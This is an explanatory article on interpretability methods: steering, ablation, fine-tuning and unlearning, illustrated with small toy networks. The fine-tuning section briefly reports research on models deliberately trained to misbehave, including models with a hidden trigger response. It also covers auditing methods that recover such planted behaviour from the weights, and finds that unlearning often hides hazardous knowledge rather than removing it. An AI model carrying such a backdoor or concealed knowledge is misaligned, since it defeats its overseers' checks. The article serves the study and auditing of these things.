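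Steering is therefore a way to check labels that come only from activations. But Ronge and colleagues found in their tests that its effects were fragile and depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Thresholds can explain why. Suppose a later neuron fires when its total input exceeds 10, and the feature reaches it through a weight of 1. The feature's highest normal activation is 4. The table shows the later neuron's activation.

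| Input from the rest of the text | Feature at 4 | Feature at 8 | Feature at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

At twice its normal maximum, the feature has an effect in only two of these three contexts. At five times the maximum, it has a strong effect in all three, although in ordinary text it would have no effect without large contributions from other features. The layer where a direction is added matters because adding it after a neuron can't affect that neuron.

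Successful steering can also give the wrong impression of which features a model uses. When both inputs to network B are on, its hidden activations are (1, 1). Pushing them against the probe's direction to (0.5, 0.5) changes the probe's answer from "both on" to "not both on", and B's outputs change too. The outputs change because the push reduces the copies of x₁ and x₂, and each output follows its own copy, so the change doesn't show that B uses the "both on" feature.

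A failed attempt at steering is also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe predicted a property accurately, but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. The model might not use that direction, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong strength or layer.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing a unit or weight to see what changes. In network A, removing the neuron lowers the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0 and leaves the outputs for the other three inputs unchanged. In network C, removing the neuron changes nothing.

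Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a unit supposedly does, then testing both what should change and what shouldn't. In B, removing h₁ changes the output for (1, 1), as expected if h₁ contributed to "both on". But it also changes the output for (1, 0), which means h₁ represents x₁ alone. Testing only (1, 1) would have missed this.

An ablation can have no effect even when the model uses the unit. Hu and colleagues cite work on attention heads in which later parts of a model partly compensated for the removal of a head, by an amount that depended on the input. Adding a backup neuron to network A produces the same effect:

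main = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

backup = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 − main)

output = 2 main + 2 backup

For (1, 1), the main neuron's activation is 0.5, which inhibits the backup just enough to keep it at 0. Removing the main neuron ends the inhibition, so the backup's activation rises to 0.5 and the output stays at 1. The output also stays at 1 if only the backup is removed, and falls to 0 only if both are removed, so someone who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

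Ablation can also exaggerate what a unit does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only temporary problems. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. Zeroing the massive activations in language models can also mislead, because the models depend on those activations only for a constant value, not for information about the text.

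### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Changing a single weight turns network C into network A. Suppose we train C to output 1 for (1, 1), with half the squared error as the loss, and adjust only its output weight v. The neuron's activation is already 0.5, so the gradient for v at the start is

(0 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.5

With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises v to 0.5 and the output to 0.25. Each later step removes a quarter of the remaining error, which falls to 0.1 after eight steps in total. The neuron's input weights and activations never change, so the network learns the new behaviour by reusing a feature it already had.

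Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, reuses functions that neurons learned in the model's original training. They compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some models had a hidden response to a trigger, some had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and others had picked up a trait from text that seemed unrelated to it.

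If neurons keep their functions during fine-tuning, explanations of the original model's neurons should still be useful afterwards. A researcher could then study what changed in the weights instead of interpreting the whole model again. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to build auditing methods that identify the trained behaviour from the weights. But these behaviours were planted, and longer training on very different material might create functions that the original model lacked.

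Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget hazardous material while keeping its other abilities. A network that has lost a behaviour may still encode the feature behind it. For example, setting A's output weight to 0 turns A into C, which still computes whether both inputs are on, but its output never shows the result. The eight steps of training above would restore most of the behaviour.

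Real unlearning methods change many weights, and not necessarily in this way. Still, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models seemed to have lost the knowledge on a standard test. By a second measure, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

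The 23 models were publicly available, not Anthropic's commercial models. The study measured whether they retained answers, not whether they could help anyone cause harm. It shows that a low test score is weak evidence that a model's parameters no longer encode something.

### Which test supports which claim

Each of the tests supports a different claim, and each can fail to answer the question a researcher started with.

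| Test | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | The feature is decodable, and the probe isn't doing all the work | Whether the network computes or uses the feature |
| Comparison with an untrained network | The result depends on training | Whether the model uses what it learned |
| Inspection of incoming weights | The parameters encode the feature | Whether inputs that activate it occur in practice |
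| Inspection of outgoing weights | Later parts could receive the feature | Whether it makes a difference to them |
| Ablation | The model uses the unit on the tested inputs | What the unit computes, and whether a backup hides its role |
| Wider range of inputs | When the feature is active, and whether its label holds | What happens on inputs that nobody has tried |

Inspecting the weights is enough for the small networks. B has no neuron that combines x₁ with x₂, and C's output weight is 0. In a language model, where features overlap and many connections are interference, the weights are harder to interpret, so the other tests matter more.

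Joshi and colleagues also match methods to the claims they can support. A good description of a feature predicts when it fires, but not what it causes. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, the circuit matters for the tested prompts, though other circuits may matter too.

Some researchers reply that they don't need to settle all of this. Joshi and colleagues discuss a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results, not by whether they explain the model. Ronge and colleagues want the field to put reliable prediction and control of a model's output ahead of interpretable representations. This is reasonable for detection. Someone who wants an alarm for inputs with both x₁ and x₂ on can use the probe on network B, even though the probe computes the feature itself. In Shone and Dunlap's comparison on harmful text, classifiers trained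 on labelled examples usually did better than individual neurons, which also supports using probes for detection.

The alarm does have to work on inputs unlike those in its training data. If x₂ was on in every training example, the probe could learn the rule h₁ > 0.5 and get every example right, but it would then give a false alarm for (1, 0). Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which nobody can separate using texts where the two always change together. Adding (1, 0) to the training data would correct the probe, and nobody would need to interpret B's weights.
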